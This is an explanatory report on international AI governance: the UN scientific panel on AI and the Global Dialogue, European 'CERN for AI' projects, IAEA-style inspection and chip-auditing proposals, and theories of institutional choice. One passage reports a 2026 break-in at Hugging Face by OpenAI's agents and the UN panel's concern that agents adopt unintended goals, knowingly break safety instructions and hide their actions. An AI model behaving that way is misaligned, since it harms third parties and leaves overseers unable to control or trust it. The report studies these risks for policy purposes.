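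Governments had a more recent example in the advisory body. Its members proposed choosing the panel through a mix of government nominations and applications, "comparable to how the Advisory Body was established". Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), follows that suggestion closely. The Secretary-General issues an open call, considers governments' nominees and draws up a list. The members serve in a personal capacity under two co-chairs and can form working groups. The advisory body had all of these features and nearly the same number of members, 39 against the panel's 40. These similarities are good evidence that governments copied the rules from a temporary committee less than two years old. They added one important requirement, that the General Assembly appoint the members.

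The wording of the panel's task is weaker evidence of borrowing. The panel's yearly report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the IPCC and IPBES describe their work in nearly the same terms. But the phrase was common among scientific panels by 2025, so the drafters could have taken it from either body or from neither.

Governments took 11 months to get from the Compact to the resolution. After consultations in January and February 2025, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) outlined an independent panel that would also give early warning of fast-moving developments. A draft of 19 March split the panel into an advisory committee of 40, elected by the General Assembly, and a group of 20 experts, appointed by the Secretary-General to oversee the reports. The final resolution has a single group of 40 instead.

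The limit on military subjects became firmer during the negotiations. *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the United Nations draft of 24 June, states only that the resolution "focuses on" AI in the non-military domain. By 17 July the draft also confined "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue" to that domain, and the Assembly kept the restriction. The panel therefore cannot assess autonomous weapons, on which Guterres has repeatedly asked for a treaty.

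### The dispute over a link to governments

Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke says the bloc asked for a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance, and for more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke was a party to the dispute, but the resolution is consistent with this account.

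The two sides had swapped positions since the 1980s, when the United States insisted on an intergovernmental panel for climate change, partly because it did not want independent scientists to set the agenda. The developing countries' position in 2025 was close to Bert Bolin's view that many of them would not trust an assessment made without their own scientists and officials.

Each side got part of what it wanted. Governments appoint the members from a list that must balance regions and include candidates from developing countries. Up to twice a year, they can also put their views to the co-chairs in the General Assembly, but they have no right to see drafts or change the text. The negotiators could not agree on detailed operating rules and, according to Oweke, adopted a vague text out of political expediency. That text does not specify how the panel should set its rules of procedure.

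| | IPCC | IPBES | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | Elected officers, mainly from people whom governments and observers nominate | An expert group that governments elect, from nominees of governments and other organisations | The Secretary-General proposes 40 people and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Who writes the rules | All member governments, in plenary | All member governments, in plenary | Left open, so in practice largely the panel |
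| Who approves the text | Governments approve the summary line by line | Governments approve the summary | The panel alone |
| How long a report takes | Six to seven years for a full cycle | About three years | One year |

The lack of rules matters most when the members disagree. Unlike the IPCC's procedures, the resolution does not require authors to describe differing views, and it does not specify whether the 40 members decide by consensus or by vote.

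*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) had suggested a compromise in the form of an elected council of 40 states, citing the governing boards of ICAO and the IAEA as examples. The council would approve each yearly report, but could change the experts' wording only by a two-thirds majority. A state that lost the vote could add a footnote of dissent. No single government could have blocked a finding, as it can in a body that works by consensus, yet most governments would have had some stake in the result. The negotiators did not adopt the idea, which would have met the developing countries' request but also created the kind of channel that richer countries opposed.

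In *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025), Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues credit the IPCC's approval procedure with securing political support, and note that its assessments underpinned the Paris climate agreement. But they call an independent panel a good choice for AI, because experts outside policymaking can diagnose a problem without prescribing a remedy. Velasco has a stake in this judgement, as head of AI policy at the UN office that coordinates the panel's secretariat. The paper also describes an international assessment of farming, completed in 2008 by more than 400 experts. It criticised industrial agriculture, and the United States, Canada and Australia rejected it. An AI panel's findings could be rejected in the same way, because they also affect powerful industries.

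Negotiators agreed that the panel should be independent of technology companies. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two members can share an employer or a nationality. The nationality rule limits the United States and China, where most leading developers are based, to four members between them. The disclosure rule does not exclude company staff, and Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology firm.

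Governments also distrusted parts of the UN, where agencies compete for donors' money and for control of digital policy. Oweke recalls that governments did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat and preferred a group drawn from several agencies. But that office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. The office's head, Amandeep Gill, was a member of the 2023 advisory body.

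### The first report and the Geneva dialogue

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI held its first meeting on 3 March 2026 and chose Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs. The panel says it first met in person in Madrid in April. On 1 July, four months after the first meeting, it published a preliminary report on seven areas, including the science of AI, the economy, human rights and child safety. The interim edition of Bengio's other project, the International AI Safety Report, had taken six months.

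The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. It also warned that policymakers need evidence to act, but that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late. Bengio's safety report of January 2025 had called this the "evidence dilemma". He probably brought the idea to the UN, much as an existing organisation brings its habits to a new task that governments give it.

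The report was ready for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brought governments, companies, academics and campaign groups to Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The UN ambassadors of Estonia and El Salvador, Rein Tammsaar and Egriselda López, co-chaired the meeting. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) reports that Tammsaar spoke beforehand of developing countries' fear that AI was advancing too fast for them ever to catch up.

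The 2023 advisers had suggested holding such a meeting twice a year alongside other UN events, and compared it with the forum where governments review progress on the UN's development goals. They also wanted governments to use it to report serious AI incidents to one another voluntarily. The General Assembly chose to hold it once a year and left incidents off its list of subjects. Leaving them out makes the dialogue easier for governments to attend, but it also dropped the proposed feature closest to the IAEA's practice of sharing information about nuclear accidents.

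The co-chairs of the Geneva meeting published a summary in September. They found that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The next Dialogue will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have the harder task of holding talks among governments to agree "common understandings" on the priorities for international governance.

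### Two assessments under Yoshua Bengio

The 2023 advisers recommended that a UN panel build on the safety report Britain had commissioned. That report now focuses on the most capable systems, while the UN panel covers opportunities as well as risks and has members from every region.

Bengio has much less authority on the UN panel than over the safety report, since he shares the chair and the General Assembly appointed his colleagues. Some panel members work for companies, whereas companies only comment on the safety report as reviewers.

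The division became less clear on 21 September 2026, when the panel published its first thematic brief, on that summer's break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Loss of control over advanced AI is a central subject of the safety report. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio said that three conditions researchers had long associated with losing control had now occurred together outside a laboratory: the AI had a goal its makers did not intend, it could pursue that goal, and nothing around it prevented this.

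The panel's default interpretation of this was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI would remain controllable. It reviewed methods from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, including incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards, and doubted that these would be enough for more capable agents.

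The brief appeared within weeks of the incident, as an advance unedited version. Neither the UN nor any government had to approve it. Line-by-line approval would have taken longer and given the American government a chance to soften findings about an American company. But, as Oweke points out, briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than the yearly report. An error in a brief could damage the panel's reputation, and perhaps the safety report's too, since Bengio is the public face of both.

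### American opposition and China's proposal

The United States supported the UN's early work on AI. In March 2024 it sponsored the General Assembly's first general resolution on the subject, and that September it joined the consensus on the Compact. The Trump administration let resolution 79/325 pass without a vote in August 2025, but a month later Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. When the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

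This objection is weak when applied to the panel, which may not even recommend a policy. It applies better to the Dialogue, where governments are supposed to agree on priorities and might later turn them into rules. President Trump has preferred to deal with companies directly. In September 2026 he and a number of executives reached an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

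China has supported the UN's work and also proposed a body of its own. At a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, a month before the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, Premier Li Qiang called for a World AI Cooperation Organization. It would promote joint innovation, help developing countries gain access to AI and coordinate national rules, and China suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. In an action plan published the same day, the government also backed the UN panel and dialogue, so it presented the new organisation as an addition to them.

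Li explained the proposal's purposes but did not compare it with an older institution. It resembles the International Organization for Mediation, which China and other countries had founded by treaty two months earlier, with its headquarters in Hong Kong. In both cases China led the proposal for an intergovernmental body, appealed mainly to developing countries and offered a Chinese city as the seat. The same foreign ministry promoted both, but that does not show that its officials modeled one on the other.

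### Guterres's call for a framework

On 23 November 2026 Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. He was speaking at the close of a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, the subject the General Assembly had left off the Dialogue's list. He suggested starting with agreement on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

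The summit's declaration, the Bridgetown Call to Action, focused on investment in developing countries. Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips that would give every country a basic level of computing power. The advisory body had similarly recommended a global fund in 2024.

The next day, Guterres told the Security Council in more detail that governments should agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", and should hold companies to account. He argued that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned the public's trust because governments held their makers responsible, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He named no organisation this time, though he had named the IAEA, ICAO and the IPCC to the Council in July 2023. He also did not say whether the framework should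 be a treaty, an agency or a set of voluntary rules.

His second term ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor will have to pursue the idea. The obvious occasions are the New York Dialogue in May 2027 and the review of the Global Digital Compact that September, when governments may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. A year is little time for this, given that governments needed 11 months to agree on the terms of a panel that can only write reports, and did so by leaving out the rules on which they disagreed.

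## What became of the CERN and IAEA proposals, 2024 to 2026

Guterres cited no older institution in November 2026, but others had kept using the two most popular comparisons of 2023, CERN and the IAEA. The European Commission used CERN's name for data centres and research funding. Scholars worked out in more detail how an IAEA for AI might operate, and company leaders kept asking for one.

### What the Commission called a CERN for AI

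In her political guidelines for 2024 to 2029, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen proposed pooling Europe's AI resources as governments had pooled theirs at CERN. The International Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* described the proposal as still "a concept in search of detailed recommendations".

Von der Leyen returned to the idea of a CERN for AI at the Paris summit in February 2025 and announced €20 billion for "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for training advanced models. Max Reddel, of the Brussels think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations, found the sum "very promising" but asked where the sites would be and how they would be run, according to Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025). Elliot Jones of the Ada Lovelace Institute in London pointed out that governments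 had not founded CERN just to pool resources.

The European Commission opened bidding for seven AI gigafactory sites on 30 July 2026. Each will have at least 100,000 advanced chips, and together they should more than double the computing power of the EU's 19 existing AI data centres (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). The chips will be American, according to Stan (2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*).

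The Commission offered €10 billion of public money and hoped to attract €20 billion from investors. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU has committed only €1 billion, from its current budget, and another €4 billion depends on its post-2027 budget, which it has not yet adopted. Participating states must at least match the EU's share, which is presumably how the Commission reaches €10 billion.

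Private consortia will raise the capital to build the gigafactories. The EU and the states will instead commit this money to buying computing time once a site is running. The EU's purchases cannot exceed 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment. A consortium may sign up the large American cloud companies as its main early customers for the remaining capacity. Open Future sees a contradiction here, because Europe wants the gigafactories to make it less dependent on those companies.

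EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, is a much closer precedent for the gigafactories than CERN. According to *Compute for Good*, its members are the Commission, 35 states and three private associations, and it has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. Its member states are also the ones that can share the cost of the gigafactories, so the EU has largely given an existing partnership a bigger task.

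The Commission also compared its programme for AI in science to CERN. Hoos and Irgens, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, describe that programme as mostly a set of calls for grant applications. In October 2026 the Commission added RAISE, a scheme under which companies and foundations provide researchers with AI models, computing time, data or training. Nvidia, Google DeepMind, Mistral and the Novo Nordisk Foundation were among the first to pledge, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). Contributions in kind caused trouble at ITER, but computing time is easier to use than reactor parts that different contributors must make fit together.

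### The laboratory of December 2026

A third project looks more like a laboratory. France, Germany and the Commission announced it in November 2025, and by January it had the support of 30 leading researchers and a launch date in late March, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*. A month later its planners still had to settle its funding, location and leadership, according to Bertuzzi's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (2026).

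On 2 December 2026 seven governments and the Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which is almost certainly the same project. The seven are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Governments will supply computing time, and private partners have promised €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and a planned start in the second quarter of 2027. The public computing time probably accounts for the difference in funding.

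| | One site | Pooled money | Open results | No commercial owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Yes, around Geneva | Yes, compulsory contributions from governments | Yes, under its treaty | Yes |
| Gigafactories | No, seven sites | Partly, through joint purchases of computing time | They sell computing time and have no research programme of their own | No, private consortia finance and run them |
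| AI in science and RAISE | No | Partly, EU grants and gifts in kind | Depends on the grant or pledge | No single owner, but companies supply many of the tools |
| EFAI | One laboratory planned | Partly, public computing time and private money | Uncertain, because it is meant to produce new companies | Yes, it is a non-profit, though with private funders |

The CERN name draws attention to the spending on the gigafactories and the science programme but conveys almost nothing about their design. Some of that spending was also still only hoped for. In a wider study of EU funding, Open Future (2026) found that published figures for AI often mix money spent with future commitments and political pledges.

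EFAI is more comparable to CERN, but it would fail several tests set by Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who lead CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories. They attribute CERN's success partly to a binding treaty, decades of purely public funding, and independence from both the Commission and industry. EFAI relies on five-year private pledges, so it would fail the tests on funding. Hoos and Irgens also value CERN's practice of giving each country a scientific delegate alongside a political one, and of sending visiting scientists home with what they have learned. CAIRNE's members would presumably benefit from a new public laboratory, but Hoos and Irgens's account of CERN is accurate enough.

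### A CERN designed like ARPA

The most detailed design is *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025). It keeps CERN's name but bases most of its research structure on ARPA, the American defence research agency that funded the beginnings of the internet. ARPA gives each programme director a budget and wide freedom to choose outside teams and to stop funding those that fail. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, had suggested an agency of this type in a report on the European economy.

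Programme directors at the new institution would fund universities and companies to work on particular problems. The institution would also employ its own researchers, who would work together under tighter security and combine promising results into large AI systems. The work would range from understanding how models reach their answers to designing chips and building applications.

A board of member countries would keep final control. Two expert boards would advise it in public, one on whether the work served the institution's mission and the other on scaling up and releasing systems. The first members would come from the EU, its close partners in the European Economic Area, Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Others might join later in a lower tier, without access to sensitive technology.

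Petropoulos and colleagues admit that the research structure cannot copy an older one, and their proposal differs from CERN in much more than its use of ARPA-style programme directors. The new institution would keep some results secret, take money from companies, license its technology and rent out spare computing power. It would be a Joint Undertaking, the EU legal form that EuroHPC uses, which avoids a new treaty but gives up the independence from EU institutions that Hoos and Irgens want. The main feature it would share with CERN is that governments pay together for something too expensive to build alone.

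The blueprint puts the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion over three years, about thirty times EFAI's initial funding. The think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, has nonetheless praised the plan behind EFAI. Its *Frontier AI Initiative* argues that a non-profit can try unusual research because it escapes the pressure to "release or perish", and supports handing successful ventures to private investors. Its *AI preparedness* recommends creating a CERN for AI, so the think tank evidently does not think Europe has one yet.

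### How an agency for AI would work

Critics in 2023 complained that nobody who wanted an IAEA for AI had explained how it would operate. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, agreed and tried to fill the gap. The scheme would build on national rules and would eventually work roughly as follows:

1. A company tells its national regulator before it starts a training run above a threshold, such as 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and submits a risk assessment.
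2. Large data centres report how heavily they use their chips. An auditor can also send a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing.
3. Government institutes test the model during training and again before release.
4. An International AI Agency sets common standards and compares them with what companies publish and what regulators and testers find. Later its own inspectors visit data centres, for example to check that nobody has tampered with the chips.
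5. A country whose rules the agency has not certified cannot import the most advanced chips. A register gives every such chip an identity, and random audits check that it is still where its owner reported it.

The last step would come from a separate Secure Chips Agreement, which would do for chips what the NPT does for nuclear supplies. Members would also receive help with skills and computing in return for inspection, restoring an exchange that OpenAI's leaders had left out. Robert Trager's 2023 plan would certify national regulators and leave them to oversee companies. Belfield's agency would inspect companies and data centres itself, though Belfield considers this a difference of degree.

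Belfield expected the agency to grow out of the safety institutes and the summits. The institutes would test new models, share their methods through the network, and agree on common safeguards at the summits before anyone monitored compliance. The testing and sharing have happened in part, but agreement on safeguards stalled in Paris, even though ministers had promised in Seoul to work on shared risk thresholds.

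Other proposals would be stricter. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed those made since 2023 and found that most would regulate models by the amount of computing used in training, with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. By Belfield's estimates, the lowest threshold would have covered GPT-2, a weak OpenAI model from 2019 that took about 2×10²¹ operations to train, and even the highest would have covered GPT-4, which took about 2×10²⁵.

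Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty under which a network of safety institutes could pause the development of a model if it posed unacceptable risks. The existing network has moved towards measurement instead, and its members have no joint power to stop a developer. The institutes would also need to know when to use such a power. Britain's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. The researcher Righetti wants tests that would convince policymakers that a model is dangerous, such as a controlled trial of whether it helps novices make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would require developers to show that a model is safe before continuing. That rule is much easier for an agency to apply, but with today's tests it could stop harmless models too.

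### Chips instead of uranium

In 2023, critics objected that AI has no equivalent of uranium for inspectors to count, and Ho and colleagues replied that inspectors could look for the computing power needed for training. Belfield extended this argument by comparing a training run with the centrifuges that enrich uranium, which inspectors already watch. In 2024, Belfield thought the largest run might need tens of millions of chips of that year's standard and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses, by 2030.

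The AI chip supply chain is also narrower than the nuclear one. Each item that nuclear suppliers control has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Only five to ten developers would need monitoring.

Falling computing costs weaken this reply, as Ho and colleagues recognised, and Belfield adds that it would suffer if developers learned to spread training over many sites. A country that could make its own advanced chips would also lose little by refusing inspection. Even if inspectors could find every chip, they would learn less than they do from finding nuclear material. Highly enriched uranium has few peaceful uses, but a data centre with 100,000 chips might be training a translation service or a model that can hack into power stations, and someone would still have to test the model to find out.

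### Inspection without enforcement

*Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) examines what happened after inspectors found violations in Iran, Syria and Russia. Its examples involve the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which can send inspectors to any of its members.

Iran began a secret nuclear programme around the end of the 1990s. An Iranian opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, exposed it in 2002, and IAEA inspectors confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. The Security Council imposed sanctions, which led to negotiations and, in 2015, to an agreement that limited Iran's programme and allowed extensive inspection. The United States withdrew in 2018 and brought back its own sanctions. Inspectors verified that Iran kept to the limits at first, but it began to exceed them as the sanctions tightened.

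The OPCW found Syria in violation of the ban on chemical weapons and suspended some of its rights as a member in 2021, but Russia protected its ally from tougher measures in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops, and imposed sanctions. Russia also lost its seat on the OPCW's governing council, but according to Wasil the organisation opened no official investigation into the alleged violations.

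Inspection is still useful despite these cases. Wasil and colleagues compare them with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it but ran a secret weapons programme, which defectors later revealed. Outsiders needed a tip from insiders in both Iran and the Soviet Union, but in Iran an international body could go and check. An agency for AI would probably need whistleblowers as much as it needed access to chips.

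Enforcement would be harder for AI than it was for Iran. The United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, can both veto Security Council action, so an agency that reported violations to the Council could expect action against almost any country except those two. Belfield's chip agreement avoids the Council, since suppliers could stop selling chips themselves. But it works against countries that buy chips and would hardly restrain the United States, whose companies design most of them. Wasil concludes that agreements of this kind last only while the great powers want them to, and that an AI agreement should aim to buy time for safety research.

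### What company leaders and governments have said

Sam Altman of OpenAI was still asking for an equivalent of the IAEA at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, nearly three years after he first proposed one. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also called for one, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted enforceable limits on AI.

Hassabis has also supported a CERN for AI. In 2024, Wasil reports, he called it the best path for the last few years before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the whole range of mental tasks. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would favour a pause in building larger models if every other big company agreed to one. "I think so," he replied, according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), adding that he had always hoped developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI approached. His answer committed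 Google to nothing because the question assumed that the other companies would agree, and getting them to agree is the main difficulty.

No government had put its own companies under international inspection by December 2026. France came closest to an official proposal. Its national AI commission recommended a World AI Organization that would set binding standards for AI systems and their auditing. Anne Bouverot, who ran the preparations for the Paris summit, wanted to launch the organization there, but the summit did not create it.

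### Whether a laboratory distracts from a treaty

Some campaigners for binding limits on AI now regard the CERN idea as a distraction. They argue that a shared laboratory would help safety if the leading companies stopped their own most advanced work and joined it, but they see no chance of that. They expect governments to pay only for a European laboratory that tries to catch up with American ones, which would add another competitor. They think political will and enforcement are lacking, rather than research, so governments should first agree which kinds of AI nobody may build and then set up an inspectorate.

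EFAI closely fits the description of what governments will pay for. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* describes EFAI's purpose as fostering new European startups, and President Macron spoke at the same Paris conference of a race that Europe wanted to win.

The claim that research is not what's missing is weaker, since Britain's testers say they cannot certify a model as safe. Petropoulos and colleagues call making advanced AI reliable "uncharted scientific territory", and they think Europe will have trouble overseeing an industry that is almost entirely outside Europe. A laboratory with its own advanced models could give inspectors better tests and European governments more influence, but one of EFAI's size would be unlikely to do much of either.

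The more ambitious plans would also need both a CERN and an IAEA. Miotti's MAGIC, for example, depends on a worldwide ban on rival projects, and someone would have to verify compliance. Wasil makes the same point about Hassabis's CERN and the "island" laboratory that Ian Hogarth once suggested. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, has proposed that countries and companies pool their resources in one civilian project, possibly spread over several sites. If such a project were meant to replace the race between companies, it would need inspectors too.

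The IAEA was already more than ten years old when the NPT gave its inspectors most of their work, although the campaigners cite nuclear history as a precedent for setting the rules before creating the inspectorate. France launched the Paris Call and EFAI within a month of each other in late 2026, which suggests a government can pursue safety rules and a laboratory at the same time. The Call has no inspectors, but the governments that signed it had avoided committing to inspections before EFAI existed.

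## Explanations of why some precedents were adopted

Governments that would not accept an inspectorate for AI were willing to sign codes, commission reports and attend summits. Political scientists and lawyers had theories about such choices long before anyone proposed an IAEA for AI. Their work suggests six explanations: the loss of sovereignty involved, the institutions already available, how closely AI resembles older problems, the level of agreement on the danger, the preferences of the strongest states and companies, and timing. Each is useful here only if some observation could count against it.

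### The cost to sovereignty

Governments may choose the model that binds them least. Research on hard and soft law, much of it from around 2000, treats hardness as a matter of degree. An agreement is hardest when it is legally binding, precise, and gives a court or another third party the authority to interpret it. Negotiators can weaken any of these features. The Council of Europe's AI convention, for example, is binding but vague. Softer agreements are easier to reach and leave governments more control over their own affairs.

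*Choosing low-cost institutions in global governance* (Abbott and Faude, 2020) applies similar reasoning to whole organisations. Informal groups of governments, networks of officials and partnerships with companies are easy to create and leave, and they take little authority from states. According to E-International Relations' *Low-Cost Institutions*, the number of informal intergovernmental organisations grew from 27 to 72 over three decades, and the number of networks of officials grew from 25 to 141. Governments deposited about 35 multilateral treaties with the UN in each decade from 1950 to 2000, but only 20 between 2000 and 2010, and none from 2011 to 2013.

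These figures do not show that sovereignty was the reason, because governments also prefer soft law when they doubt that current rules will suit future conditions, which is a sensible worry about AI. Nuclear history provides more direct evidence. Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* finds that the non-proliferation system contains the instruments states would agree to, rather than the most foolproof ones.

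Lawyers disagree about how much sovereignty a state loses to international law. Hathaway (2008) thinks that critics sometimes called the "New Sovereigntists" overstate the loss when they complain that international law takes authority away from domestic lawmakers. But their complaint can still influence a government that believes it.

If governments chose a binding model when a softer one could have done the same job, that would count against the sovereignty explanation. The IPCC's line-by-line approval is harder to interpret because it gives governments control over the text but also ties them to it. If concern for sovereignty can explain both adopting and dropping this procedure, it doesn't really explain either choice.

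### Available machinery

Jupille, Mattli and Snidal, in *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce*, argue that governments do not look for the best possible arrangement. They start with what they have and stop at the first option that is good enough:

1. They use the obvious existing institution, as when the SARS virus appeared and the World Health Organization took it up.
2. If several institutions could do the job, they select one. A North American trade dispute could go to the regional trade body or the World Trade Organization (WTO).
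3. If none is suitable, they change an existing one, as European governments have done by revising the EU's treaties.
4. They create a new institution only rarely, most often after a breakdown or a major crisis. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) date from the end of the Second World War.

Institutions can be slow to create even when the need for them is clear. By the middle of the nineteenth century, merchants in Egypt were asking for a way to settle international trade disputes. The Mixed Courts, the first international tribunals for such cases, opened in 1876 after long negotiations.

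Under this theory, the OECD was the natural choice to monitor the Hiroshima Code. The theory would be less convincing if governments often founded new bodies while competent ones were available, and E-International Relations gives several examples of this from outside AI. Governments created the FATF in 1989, although the IMF and the OECD could have worked on money laundering, and a Financial Stability Forum in 1999, although the IMF, the OECD and the World Bank already dealt with finance. Abbott and Faude conclude that cheap, informal options make creation more likely than earlier research had assumed. However, the FATF's secretariat is at the OECD, so governments reused an old organisation while creating a new one. Testing the theory fairly therefore requires checking whether a body's staff and budget are new, as well as its name.

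### Fit with the older problem

The theory of "rational design" (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) assumes a more deliberate choice. According to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault et al., 2026), the theory holds that an institution's rules on matters such as membership and voting depend on the kind of cooperation problem it must solve. This implies that governments will adopt an older model when AI poses a problem similar to the one that model was built to solve. Snidal also helped develop the theory of available machinery, which treats perfect design as an extreme case.

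Trade offers some support for the rational design explanation. A government can gain by breaking a trade agreement while others keep to it, so its partners want binding rules and enforcement, which informal bodies cannot provide. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised* (2020) contrasts trade, where the WTO dominates, with environmental policy, which governments have spread across many agreements. Rational design would predict many environmental agreements if environmental problems differ too much for a single organisation to handle.

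Whether a precedent seems to fit AI depends on which features people compare. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI, as a general-purpose technology, differs too fundamentally from nuclear technology for the comparison to guide policy. Supporters of chip inspections compare only one input, computing hardware, with uranium. Bak-Coleman and others, cited in *International AI Institutions*, point out a similar difficulty with the IPCC comparison, since climate scientists have rich data while researchers on digital technology often cannot get the data they need.

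This explanation would be less plausible if governments adopted a model even though AI lacked the feature that made it work, or rejected a model that fit AI well. Someone has to judge the fit before governments choose, because in hindsight people can find some similarity between almost any two problems.

### Agreement on the danger

Inspectors need to know what they are trying to prevent, so governments may have to agree on the danger first. This explanation comes mainly from comparisons with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that several scholars, including Simon Chesterman, contrast the lack of consensus on AI risks with the reaction to the bombing of Hiroshima. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) goes further, arguing that major changes to international institutions require a crisis. The League of Nations was founded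 after the First World War and the UN after the Second, and the use of gas in the trenches contributed much to the modern taboo against chemical weapons.

Agreement about a danger is not enough to make governments act on it. By 1946 everyone at the UN knew what an atomic bomb could do, yet the Baruch Plan failed. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Chesterman adds that scientists largely agree about climate change, but governments still find it hard to act.

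Under this explanation, governments must agree about the danger before they will create a strict inspection system, but agreement may not be enough. A strict system founded while governments openly disagreed about the danger would therefore count against the explanation, even though a failure to inspect despite agreement would not.

### The strongest states and companies

International law binds only states that consent to it, and no authority can force a powerful state to comply. *Law for States* (Goldsmith and Levinson, 2009) concludes that the content of international law often reflects the interests of powerful states, and that these states may ignore rules that don't, or interpret them so that they impose no constraint.

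*Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* (Roger 2016) argues that informal bodies benefit people inside those states by letting officials keep control of their own international work and helping politicians get around domestic opponents. Roger found statistical support for this in data on organisations created between 1950 and 2005. If Roger is right, many informal bodies may be poorly suited to the problems they are supposed to solve, which would also be evidence against rational design.

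Chesterman thinks this explanation should now include companies. A few firms control much of the computing power and decide what to build and when to release it. They increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals. But American export controls on chips show that at least one government can still restrict these firms.

The clearest evidence against the explanation would be an institutional model that constrained the United States, China and the leading developers even though they all opposed it. A new body with no power over them would be a weak test. The explanation also needs to specify whose wishes count when powerful actors disagree. OpenAI's leaders asked for an inspectorate that the US government did not want, so without that detail the explanation would fit whether or not one was created.

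### Timing

Summit hosts need something to announce, and officials can draft a declaration in months, whereas an inspectorate needs a treaty, staff and tested methods. Abbott and Faude come closest to a theory of this, since they study institutions that are quick to set up and change. After the financial crisis of 2008, for example, the G20 turned the Financial Stability Forum into the Financial Stability Board in 2009.

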